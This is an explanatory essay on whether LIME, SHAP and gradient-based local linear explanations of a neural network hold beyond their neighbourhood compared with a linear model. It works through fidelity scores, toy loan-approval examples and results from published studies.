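# Whether local explanations of a neural network hold beyond their neighbourhood, compared with a linear model

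## Local linear explanations and how their fidelity is scored

A local linear explanation is a short list of feature weights used to explain one output of a machine-learning model. Software produces the list by fitting a simple linear function, the surrogate g, to the model, called the black-box model f, around a single input x. The fitting needs only f's outputs, so the same procedure works on a regression with twenty coefficients and a neural network with millions.

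Suppose a bank's model declines a loan application and the applicant receives a list of feature weights showing that her short credit history counted heavily against her and her low debt counted slightly in her favour. These weights concern one decision, and may or may not describe how the model treats other applicants, or how it would treat her after a large change, such as ten more years of credit history. People do rely on explanations in this broader way. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, mention the credit sector, where explanations guide applicants in changing their position to get a loan approved. Whether that is safe depends on what kind of function f is and on what someone measured before calling the explanation faithful.

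A classifier sorts inputs into classes, here "approve" and "decline", usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where it switches from one class to the other. The logit is the score s before the classifier turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In logistic regression the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the boundary is flat and the same weights apply to every applicant. A ReLU network passes the input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Its logit is linear within each patch of the input space, but the weights differ between patches, so the boundary can bend where patches meet.

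### How LIME builds a surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known procedure for local linear explanations. It works as follows on a table of loan applicants.

1. LIME generates artificial applicants, 5,000 by default, by perturbing the feature values.
2. It queries f on each of them and records the output, which for a classifier is the probability of a class.
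3. It gives each artificial applicant a weight that falls with distance from the real one.
4. It selects a limited number of features, ten by default, and fits a weighted ridge regression to them (least squares with a small penalty on the squared size of the coefficients).
5. It reports the coefficients, largest first.

The general objective that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote down is

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

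Here G is the set of linear functions, z is a perturbed input, and z′ is the same input in the simplified form the explanation uses. D is a distance, and γ is the kernel width, which sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from x. Ω penalises complexity; in the original paper it limits the explanation to at most K non-zero weights.

For tabular data, LIME's software by default divides every continuous feature into quartiles, according to its documentation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this default mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each artificial applicant, the software picks a random bin on every feature and then a value inside that bin. The surrogate receives only a simplified form, a yes or no for each feature indicating whether the bin matches the real applicant's. The software measures distance by counting the features whose bins differ.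 The samples therefore come from the whole range of the training data, and only the kernel makes the fit local. The software also samples each feature independently, so the samples don't preserve correlations in the real data, such as one between income and loan size.

Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficients depend only on which bins the applicant's features fall into. Two people who share a bin on every feature therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if f approves one and declines the other. The default surrogate is also a step function of the original features, so it has no slope to compare with the slope of f. Comparing slopes requires switching the bins off, as in the version Amparore and colleagues describe, which adds Gaussian noise to x. The noise has the same variance as the training data, so this neighbourhood is also wide before the kernel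 narrows it.

Published accounts differ slightly on the default kernel width. Amparore and colleagues give it as 0.75√d for d features, which matches the code, while Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), about 15 per cent wider. The width grows with √d because typical distances do, but this scaling does not guarantee that the weights separate near points from far ones well when there are many features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They list the perturbation distribution among the choices that an explainer cannot avoid, since it determines which neighbourhood counts as local, and ask researchers to report it along with the weights.

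### Gradients and SHAP values as linear surrogates

Shrinking the neighbourhood leads to the gradient, the vector of f's partial derivatives. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a stripped-down LIME with no bins, no penalty, equal weights and Gaussian samples centred on x with variance σ². They proved that its expected coefficients equal the average gradient of f over those samples:

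$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[\nabla f(a)\bigr]=\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\,\mathrm{cov}\bigl(a,f(a)\bigr).$$

As σ approaches zero, the average approaches the gradient at x if f is smooth there, and the surrogate approaches the tangent g(z) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x). A gradient explanation is therefore a local linear explanation whose neighbourhood has shrunk to a point. But a smaller σ weakens the guarantee that similar inputs get similar explanations. Agarwal and colleagues bound how fast the coefficients can change between inputs by the largest gradient of f divided by 2σ, so halving σ doubles the difference the bound allows between the explanations of two similar applicants.

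SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory to divide the gap between f(x) and a base value among the features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define each feature's share φᵢ as the change it makes when it enters, averaged over every order in which the features could enter. They also showed that a LIME-style regression with one particular kernel computes these shares. To turn the shares into a surrogate, Amparore and colleagues divide each one by the feature's difference from its background value μᵢ, usually its average in the data, which gives a slope φᵢ/(xᵢ − μᵢ). If every feature is measured from its background value, the resulting surrogate g matches f at x and at the background input, but it is not fitted to points around x.

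### The common scores

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that f may be too curved near x for any linear function to approximate it well. They suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the samples and showing the result to the user. This estimate is a local fidelity score. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics for explanations, describes comparing a surrogate's outputs with those of f as a common strategy. The local version compares them only in a neighbourhood of the input.

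Take sample points z₁ to z_m with weights πᵢ, and let f̄ be the weighted mean of f over them. The weighted R-squared is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

LIME's software returns an R² with each explanation. A value of 1 means that g fits perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that a negative value means g does worse than a constant.

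Mean error drops the denominator and stays in the units of f's output. The usual form is the root mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2},$$

which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes on 50,000 synthetic points within a stated radius of the input. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses weighted squared and absolute errors alongside R².

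For classifiers, one can compare labels and ignore the size of the outputs. Label agreement is the share of points that f and g put in the same class. The F1 score, which Amparore and colleagues use, treats f's labels as the truth and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of points that both functions put in the positive class, FP the number that only g puts there, and FN the number that only f puts there.

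The scores can disagree about the same surrogate. Here are five equally weighted variants of one applicant, with invented probabilities of approval and a threshold of 0.5:

| Variant | f | g | Label from f | Label from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | decline | decline |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | decline | decline |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | decline | approve |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.53 | approve | approve |
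| 5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | approve | approve |

The RMSE is 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, and R² is 0.83. Label agreement and F1 are both 0.80 because variant 3 is close to the threshold, and a small error puts the surrogate's prediction on the opposite side from f's. If f had stayed within 0.02 of 0.50 on all five variants, errors of the same size would have made R² −1 or lower. If f declines everyone in a neighbourhood, a surrogate that always declines has perfect label agreement, whatever its weights.

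The score also depends on which points are used to compute it. *ABLE* (2025) fits its surrogate on one part of the neighbourhood sample and computes R² on the rest, which guards against overfitting. It tests each rival method on points from that method's own neighbourhood, so the R² values it compares are computed on different points. Amparore and colleagues instead score every method on LIME's neighbourhood, and acknowledge that this could favour LIME, which minimises error on that neighbourhood.

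None of these scores uses the real outcome, which is whether the applicant would have repaid. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to regression networks and found that several had high fidelity to the network but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate can therefore have a high R² against f and still miss whatever made the network worth using.

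### Agreement at the point, over the neighbourhood and beyond it

Calling an explanation faithful may mean that g agrees with f at x, across the neighbourhood of x, or beyond it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Agreement at the point means g(x) = f(x). Lundberg and Lee require this under the name local accuracy, as do Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, where it is called anchoring. Amparore and colleagues score it as max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|), with g restricted to the features shown to the user. LIME does not guarantee agreement and systematically failed to achieve it in the benchmarks of Koriche and colleagues. When agreement fails, the surrogate can even place the applicant in the opposite class from f. SHAP guarantees agreement for the full list of features, but shortening the list can break it.

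*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical analysis of LIME, suggests using the surrogate's error at x as a hint of how reliable the explanation is. A large error is a warning, but a small error shows very little about reliability, because a linear function with any slope can match the network's output at a single point.

An invented example from Koriche and colleagues illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. A model gives an applicant an interest rate of 8 per cent. The explanation codes each condition as +1 if she meets it and −1 if she does not, with a weight of −0.03 on a low debt ratio and −0.11 on a credit history of at least ten years. She meets only the debt condition, so the surrogate gives −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08, which matches the model. If her history reached ten years, the same weights would give −0.03 − 0.11 = −0.14, an interest rate of minus 14 per cent.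 The weights are a valid breakdown of the one rate she received, which is how Koriche and colleagues present them, but they fail as a forecast when a single feature changes.

Agreement over the neighbourhood is what R², mean error and F1 measure. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, distinguish two ways of averaging it. Neighbourhood fidelity takes the explanation made for x and tests it on points x′ nearby:

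$$\mathrm{NF}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g_x(x')-f(x'))^2\bigr].$$

The mirrored version swaps the roles. It takes an explanation made for a nearby point x′ and tests it on the real input x:

$$\mathrm{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g_{x'}(x)-f(x))^2\bigr].$$

For the loan applicant, the mirrored version comes closer to testing whether weights made for someone similar would have described her. Nagarajan and Li argue that it is also less sensitive to erratic behaviour of f on artificial inputs unlike any real data, because it always tests the explanation on a real input. With either version, the result applies to the neighbourhood N_x that the researcher chose.

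LIME's objective barely penalises even large errors in g beyond the neighbourhood, because the kernel weight there is close to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in the original paper that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

One way to test whether an explanation holds beyond its neighbourhood is to check whether other inputs with the property it cites get the same prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls this measure sufficiency. Koriche and colleagues use a closely related measure, the relevance error. If an explanation cites only an income of at least 65k and a debt ratio of at most 30 per cent, and 2 per cent of the applicants who meet both conditions get a different decision, its relevance error is 0.02. A linear explanation applies to other inputs with the same weighted sum as the input being explained.

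Koriche and colleagues also proved a link between relevance and fidelity for yes-or-no features and weights that satisfy anchoring, so the result does not cover ordinary LIME output. With k features in the explanation, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−κ))^k times the fidelity error (a normalised mean squared error), where κ sets how tightly the distribution of other applicants clusters around x. For k = 5 and a fidelity error of 0.02, the bound on the relevance error is about 0.026 at κ = 3. But at that κ each feature differs from the applicant's own with a probability of only about 5 per cent, so the bound mostly concerns people nearly identical to her. At κ = 0, where every possible profile counts equally, the bound is 0.64, which is hardly a guarantee for an approve-or-decline decision.

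## Why one neighbourhood fixes a linear model's boundary but not a network's

If f is linear, a surrogate that fits it around one applicant also fits it for every other applicant. A neural network's slope can change further away, and samples taken near the applicant may not reflect that change. LIME and SHAP also introduce errors, some of which appear even when f is linear, so a wrong explanation of a network does not prove that the network's nonlinearity caused the error.

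### The linear case

Suppose f(z) = w·z + b for inputs with d features. The gradient is w at every point, so anyone who knows the value and the gradient at x can compute f at any other input:

$$f(z)=f(x)+w\cdot(z-x).$$

This holds however far z is from x. If f is a logit, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the right-hand side equals zero, so one value and one gradient determine the whole boundary.

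Least squares recovers the same function without access to the gradient, provided that the samples z₁ to z_m have positive weights and do not all lie on one flat surface of lower dimension (a line, if there are two features). Choosing g = f makes every residual zero, so the minimum weighted error is zero. Any linear g that achieves this minimum must equal f at every sample. The difference g − f is also linear, possibly with a constant, so it can be zero at all these samples only if it is zero everywhere. The fit therefore returns f exactly.

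This argument does not depend on the size of the neighbourhood or the kernel width. Samples within one dollar of the applicant's income give the same weights as samples from the whole population, apart from rounding error. The argument does require that g uses all the original features, that the regression has no penalty, and that the output being explained is linear in the inputs.

### Logistic regression explained through its probability

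Logistic regression fails the last of these conditions when the software explains the probability, as LIME does by default for classifiers. The logit s is linear in the inputs, but the probability p is an S-shaped function of s.

An applicant with a logit of 3 has a probability of approval, p, of 0.953. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w, here about 0.045w. It points in the same direction as w, so the tangent gets the ratios between the feature weights right. But the probability has nearly levelled off, so the tangent is shallow. It falls by 0.045 per logit unit and needs about 10 units to fall the 0.453 to one half, while the true boundary is only 3 units away. Between a logit of 0 and a logit of about −7, the model declines applicants but the tangent still gives them a probability above one half. At −7, the model's probability of approval is only about 0.001.

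In general the tangent crosses one half at a distance of

$$\frac{p-\tfrac12}{p(1-p)}=\sinh(s)$$

logit units, where the true distance is s. At a logit of 1 the two nearly agree (1.2 against 1). At a logit of 5 the tangent places the boundary 74 units away.

For logistic regression, the boundary is most misplaced in the smallest neighbourhoods, and widening the neighbourhood helps. Agarwal and colleagues' result for Gaussian samples centred on x implies that the expected coefficients are the average of p(1 − p)w over the samples, which is still a multiple of w. If the samples' logits have a standard deviation of 3 around the applicant's 3, the fitted line crosses one half about 3.9 units from the applicant. As the spread grows further, this distance approaches the correct value of 3.

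The simplest remedy is to explain the logit instead of the probability. For a linear model, the fit is then exact at every neighbourhood size. The logit can be computed from the model's output p as log(p/(1 − p)), so black-box access is enough as long as the model returns unrounded probabilities.

### A network with one bend

A small network shows what changes when f itself bends. Let its logit be

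$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2-|x_1|=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1),$$

where ReLU replaces a negative value with zero. Say that x₂ is a score for the applicant's income, and x₁ is how far the loan she wants is above or below the usual size. The bank dislikes unusual loans in both directions. The boundary is the V-shaped line x₂ = |x₁|.

An applicant at (2, 3) has a logit of 1 and gets her loan. The gradient there is (−1, 1), so the tangent surrogate is g = x₂ − x₁. For positive x₁, the surrogate equals the network exactly, and its boundary matches the right arm of the network's V-shaped boundary. For negative x₁, it is too high by 2|x₁|, and its boundary continues down and to the left while the network's turns back up. The surrogate's weights imply that asking for less will improve her chances, which is true only until x₁ reaches zero. At x₁ = −4 with the same income, her logit would be 7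 under the surrogate but −1 under the network, which would decline her.

The scores can be computed over a square centred on (2, 3), with every point counted equally. With a half-width of 2, the square stops at the bend and the tangent agrees with the network on every label. With a half-width of 4, x₁ runs from −2 to 6 and x₂ from −1 to 7. The tangent and the network then give different labels wherever x₁ is negative and x₂ lies between x₁ and −x₁. This region has an area of 3.5 out of 64, so label agreement is still about 94.5 per cent.

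| Half-width of the square | Label agreement of the tangent | R² of the tangent | Weight on x₁ if the surrogate is refitted to the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 94.5% | 0.84 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 84.1% | 0.22 | −0.30 |

For the linear model x₂ − x₁, the entries would be 100 per cent, 1.00 and −1.00 in every row.

Label agreement is a lenient measure here. It never falls below 75 per cent, however large the square grows, even though the surrogate misses one of the boundary's two arms completely. Refitting the surrogate to a larger square doesn't recover that arm. At a half-width of 4, the refitted surrogate has an R² of 0.93, higher than the tangent's, but its boundary, x₂ = 1.125 + 0.69x₁, matches neither arm. As the square grows, the weight on x₁ shrinks towards zero because the two slopes of |x₁| cancel. The result is an explanation in which the size of the loan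 hardly matters.

We can also write the network as a linear model plus a correction, x₂ − x₁ − 2·ReLU(−x₁). Wherever x₁ is positive, including at (2, 3), the ReLU term is zero and has zero gradient. Changing its coefficient from 2 to 0 or 50 would therefore not change the tangent or any sample with positive x₁. Each coefficient gives the left part of the boundary a different slope, yet all of them are compatible with a perfect fit on the small square. We could rule out these alternatives for the linear model only because we already knew that f was linear.

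A trained network has many such units, and one has to measure how far an input lies from the nearest bend. Researchers disagree about whether the gradient at that input is still informative about the network as a whole.

### What LIME recovers from a linear model

LIME's default settings for tabular data do not meet the conditions of the least-squares argument, because the surrogate sees only whether each feature falls in the applicant's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values that the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. For a linear f with weight a_j on feature j, their formula amounts to

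$$\beta_j=a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\mathrm{in}}-m_j^{\mathrm{out}}\bigr),$$

where m_j^in is the average of feature j over samples in the applicant's bin, and m_j^out its average over samples outside it. A regression on a yes-or-no feature measures the difference in average output between the two groups, and because LIME samples the features independently, the other features cancel out. The proof leaves out LIME's ridge penalty, but simulations with the default penalty and with ten and twenty features matched the formula.

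For a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true weight, and a feature that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero. The scaling factor depends on the bins and the training data but not on the kernel width, because the software down-weights a sample by the same amount for falling outside the applicant's bin on a feature, however far outside it falls.

Garreau and von Luxburg had proved an earlier version of this in *Explaining the Explainer*, for Gaussian data and a kernel that uses ordinary distance. There too, the average coefficients are proportional to f's partial derivatives when f is linear, but the factor depends on the kernel width because samples just outside the bin count for more than distant ones. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, only the first feature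 remained in the explanation. The researchers advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. They also found that the surrogate's value at x generally differs from f(x), even for a linear f.

Under the default kernel, changing the width cannot remove a feature from a linear model's explanation, but changing the bins can. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10 on ten features, changing the number of bins from four to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. With five equal bins, an input near zero falls in the middle bin. That bin averages 0 and so do the other four combined, so the factor is 0. With four bins, the input might fall between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the factor is the difference, 3.33.

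The formula extends to any f that is a sum of functions of single features, with the average of that function replacing a_j times the average of the feature. The network x₂ − |x₁| is such a sum, so its default LIME coefficients can be worked out by hand. Here are the coefficients for x₁ with four bins on the same evenly spread data:

| x₁ lies between | Linear model x₂ − x₁ | Network x₂ − \|x₁\| |
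|---|---|---|
| −10 and −5 | 10.00 | −3.33 |
| −5 and 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0 and 5 | −3.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 and 10 | −10.00 | −3.33 |

The third row shows the applicant at (2, 3). The two models agree at every positive x₁ and have the same gradient at her position, yet default LIME gives x₁ opposite signs. Both signs are correct, because LIME compares her bin with the rest of the data. In that comparison, her loan counts in her favour under the network because it is close to the usual size, and against her under the linear model because it is larger than average. But a reader who mistakes the coefficient for a slope will get the network wrong even next to x. In the linear column, the sign changes when x₁ crosses zero, although the slope is −1 throughout.

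For functions that mix features, the kernel width again affects the explanation under the default settings. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a kernel regressor (a smooth non-linear model) trained on wine measurements, one feature's coefficient in the explanation changed sign.

LIME for images works on patches of similar pixels called superpixels. It switches superpixels off at random, by default replacing each with its own average colour, and regresses the model's output on which ones were left on. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that if f is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights λ_u, the coefficient of superpixel J approaches

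$$\beta_J=\sum_{u\in J}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

where ξ_u is the pixel's value and ξ̄_u its replacement. The kernel width again drops out. The individual pixel weights cannot be read off from these sums, though, and a patch of uniform colour gets a coefficient of zero whatever its weights, because replacing it with its average colour changes nothing.

The same paper also considers a nonlinear f, a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. The shape spans two superpixels. In the simple case of a wide kernel and blacked-out patches, each superpixel gets a coefficient of about one half. But blacking out either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, twice the drop its coefficient predicts.

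Garreau and Mardaoui then asked whether a network's tangent at the image could replace f in their linear formula. They expected this to work badly, because the output of the InceptionV3 image classifier varies unevenly along the straight path from the image to its replacement, and the gradient can be almost zero where the network is very confident. So they averaged the gradients along the path instead. For a network with one hidden layer, the five superpixels with the largest coefficients under this approximation were almost the same as LIME's, with an overlap of 0.99 (shared superpixels divided by all those on either list). The overlap fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network and to 0.35 for InceptionV3, where chance would give about 0.05. Even a slope averaged over the whole path therefore matched LIME less well as the networks became more complex, although these networks differ in more than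 depth and neither explanation is known to be correct.

### Failures on linear models in practice

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on linear and logistic regressions trained on 40 tabular datasets. For logistic regression, they applied the explainers to the logit, which is exactly linear in the inputs. They took each feature's weight times its value as the true explanation, ranked the features by the absolute size of this product, and correlated that ranking with the explainer's, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. They expected average correlations above 0.7 and none below 0.5.

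LIME averaged 0.885 and SHAP 0.92 on linear regression. On logistic regression they averaged 0.258 and 0.212.

Curvature cannot explain the gap, because the explainers received a linear function both times. Almost the whole failure is in datasets with categorical features, such as housing status. On the 14 of the 20 classification datasets that include them, LIME and SHAP both average about 0.01. On the six with only numerical features, LIME averages 0.84 and SHAP 0.68. But the two groups of datasets also differ in other ways, and when Rahnama and colleagues converted numerical features into categorical ones in synthetic data, the scores for logistic regression fell only slightly.

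Explainers may score badly partly because of the "true" contributions they are compared with. Rahnama and colleagues coded each category as its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 otherwise. Suppose housing status has three columns: renting, owning and living with family. Adding 1 to all three weights and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves every real applicant's logit unchanged, since exactly one of the columns is 1. But it changes the "true" contribution of the column that applies, and with it the ranking. An explainer could therefore describe the model's behaviour on real applicants perfectly and still score badly. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that an additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated.

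SHAP also uses a different baseline from the yardstick, so the two can give different values that are both correct. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives a_j times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If 40 per cent of applicants rent and renting has a weight of 2, an applicant who doesn't rent gets 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8 from SHAP and 0 from the yardstick.

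In an earlier version of the study, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, defended the yardstick as the only decomposition that the model itself uses to compute its logit. That is a fair description of the computation. But it depends on where each feature has its zero, which the person preparing the data decides. Their own results on preprocessing show how much can change with that choice:

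| Scaling of the numerical features | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.497 | 0.396 |
| Min-max (smallest value 0, largest 1) | 0.150 | 0.397 |
| Robust scaling | 0.315 | 0.618 |

These are average rank correlations for logistic regression, and the models' accuracy hardly changed between the rows. The choice of zero doesn't fully explain these results. Standardising puts the average of each numerical feature at zero, where SHAP and the yardstick agree, and min-max scaling moves that average away from zero. That shift should have lowered SHAP's score, but the score stayed the same.

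The scores also changed substantially between the two versions of the study. LIME's average for logistic regression on standardised data fell from 0.497 to 0.258 on what appear to be the same 20 datasets, and from 0.779 to −0.017 on the Titanic passenger data. The later version tuned the models more thoroughly and explained the predicted class instead of a fixed one. In a two-class problem, the second change only flips the signs, which does not affect the score. I would not rely much on any single average here, but the finding that default explainers can fail on a linear function still holds, because Garreau and von Luxburg's theory independently predicts it.

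*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* reports a similar test on a wider range of models, including neural networks with a known additive structure. All five explainers tested, including LIME and SHAP, eventually misattributed feature importance, especially where features interact. The predictors are additive but not necessarily linear, so some of the errors could come from the shape of f.

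### Separating the explainer's errors from the model's

One source of confusion is that explanation methods have different aims. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues) separates methods that fit a simple function to f in a neighbourhood from methods that divide a prediction among the features. In an example from the 2021 study by Rahnama and colleagues, a logistic regression has a weight of 0.422 on each of two features, and the input is (1, 0). Both slopes are 0.422, but the contributions are 0.422 and 0 because the second feature's value is zero. Someone who wants the boundary needs the slopes, and would be wrong to conclude from the contributions that the second feature has no effect.

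A linear function makes a good control if the explainer is run on it with the same samples and settings as on the network. Any error there comes from the explainer, because a linear surrogate can match a linear function exactly. For x₂ − x₁, least squares on the original features has no error on any of the three squares. For x₂ − |x₁|, the same procedure gives an R² of 0.93 at a half-width of 4, and the shortfall from 1 is due to the bend.

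This control would expose the error caused by limiting the number of features. If a linear model uses 20 independent features with equal weights and equal spread, and LIME keeps its default of ten, R² is 0.5 in a neighbourhood of any size. The ten reported weights can all be correct, but they do not determine the boundary without the other ten.

The ridge penalty is harder to deal with because its effect depends on the neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg found it negligible at the default settings and noticeable at small kernel widths. For unbinned, independent features with equal weight on every sample, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by S/(S + 1), where S is the number of samples times the feature's variance and 1 is the default penalty. With 5,000 samples and a standard deviation of 1, the coefficients shrink by 0.02 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.01, S is 0.5 and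 they shrink to a third of their true size, which puts the surrogate's boundary three times too far from x. A linear model doesn't require such a small neighbourhood, but a network often does because a small one is more likely to avoid the bends. The penalty then has to shrink with the neighbourhood.

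## The case that an explanation need only be right near its input

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, did not claim that its weights would hold far from the input. They asked only for local fidelity, because a feature that matters across a whole population may not matter for one person, and vice versa. They considered local fidelity the minimum for an explanation to be meaningful. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but they wrote that finding one people can read remained a challenge for complex models.

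"Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares this with what she knows about flu and decides whether to rely on the prediction. She doesn't need to know how the model treats patients with other symptoms to make that decision.

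Someone contesting a loan decision may also need only a local explanation. Suppose the bank recorded her credit history as two years when it was three. She wants to know whether that entry counted against her and whether correcting it would help. Weights that are accurate within a year or two of her record are enough to answer both questions, and her complaint doesn't depend on how the network treats people with thirty years of history. She would need an explanation that holds further from her record only if she asked a broader question, such as what she should change over the next decade.

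Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to help users judge whole models, and proposed showing them several explanations of representative inputs. In one of their cases, a text classifier with a curved boundary sorted posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were labelled "atheism". The local explanation gave reason to suspect a problem, and a count over the training data showed that it went beyond one post.

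### One objective with many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put this view in a general form. They proved that eight popular explanation methods all solve versions of one problem, which is to pick the simple function that best imitates f on random perturbations of x:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

Here ξ is the perturbation, Z is the distribution it comes from, and the loss ℓ measures the disagreement between f and g. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ:

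| Method | How it perturbs x | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with Gaussian samples and no bins) | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of x) | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | adds noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
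| Gradient × input | scales it by a factor that approaches 1 | gradients |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | switch random sets of features off, with different weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | singles out one feature at a time | outputs |

On this account, two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong, because they approximate f at different points. Han and colleagues tested this on a network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They perturbed the features that each explanation ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change being better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and the two methods that scale the input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The methods that did best were the ones that perturb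 the input in the same way as the test.

They also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\max_{x}\ell(f,g,x)$$

be the worst error of the best simple function over the whole input space (in slightly simplified notation). Every g in G then misses f by at least d somewhere. So however well g fits one neighbourhood, another neighbourhood exists that contains such a point, and the largest error there is at least d.

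For example, in the network x₂ − |x₁| from the previous section, if x₁ runs from −6 to 6, the linear function with the smallest maximum error replaces |x₁| with the constant 3. It is off by 3 logit units at x₁ = 0 and at both ends, so every linear explanation is off by at least 3 somewhere in that range. The tangent at (2, 3) is exact for positive x₁ but off by 12 at x₁ = −6.

If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem sets no limit. In that case, Han and colleagues require a method to recover f everywhere, as a sanity check. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient passed this check on a linear regression. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input failed because they returned each feature's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its value, instead of the weight itself.

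The theorem does not specify where the bad neighbourhood lies. It might be among incomes that no applicant has, or a few dollars away from x. Han and colleagues conclude that one must choose a neighbourhood before looking for the best explanation, and that the formula then determines the answer. A defender of local explanations therefore still has to decide which neighbourhood to use.

### A neighbourhood that is too wide

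Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed how LIME's default choice can go wrong. They trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on part of a 1,000-point half-moons dataset, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. They then ran LIME on three points in different parts of the data. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three boundaries had similar slopes. For one point, LIME's boundary sloped upwards where the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped downwards.

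The cause is the way LIME draws its samples. Laugel and colleagues describe them as coming from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data, wherever x is. With two standardised features, the default kernel width is about 1.06, so a sample one standard deviation from x still gets 41 per cent of the weight of a sample at x. Multiplying the sampling density by the kernel gives another normal distribution, which is effectively the neighbourhood LIME uses. Its centre lies 36 per cent of the way from x to the average of the data, and its standard deviation is 0.6 on each feature. The neighbourhoods of all three points are therefore wide and shifted towards the middle, and the surrogates pick up the overall trend of the data.

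Laugel and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the labels of f and g on points drawn evenly from a ball around x. Agreement was clearly worse in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what a local method should produce. They tested a random forest, not a neural network, but the same mechanism can do harm whenever the decision boundary is curved, and does none when f is linear.

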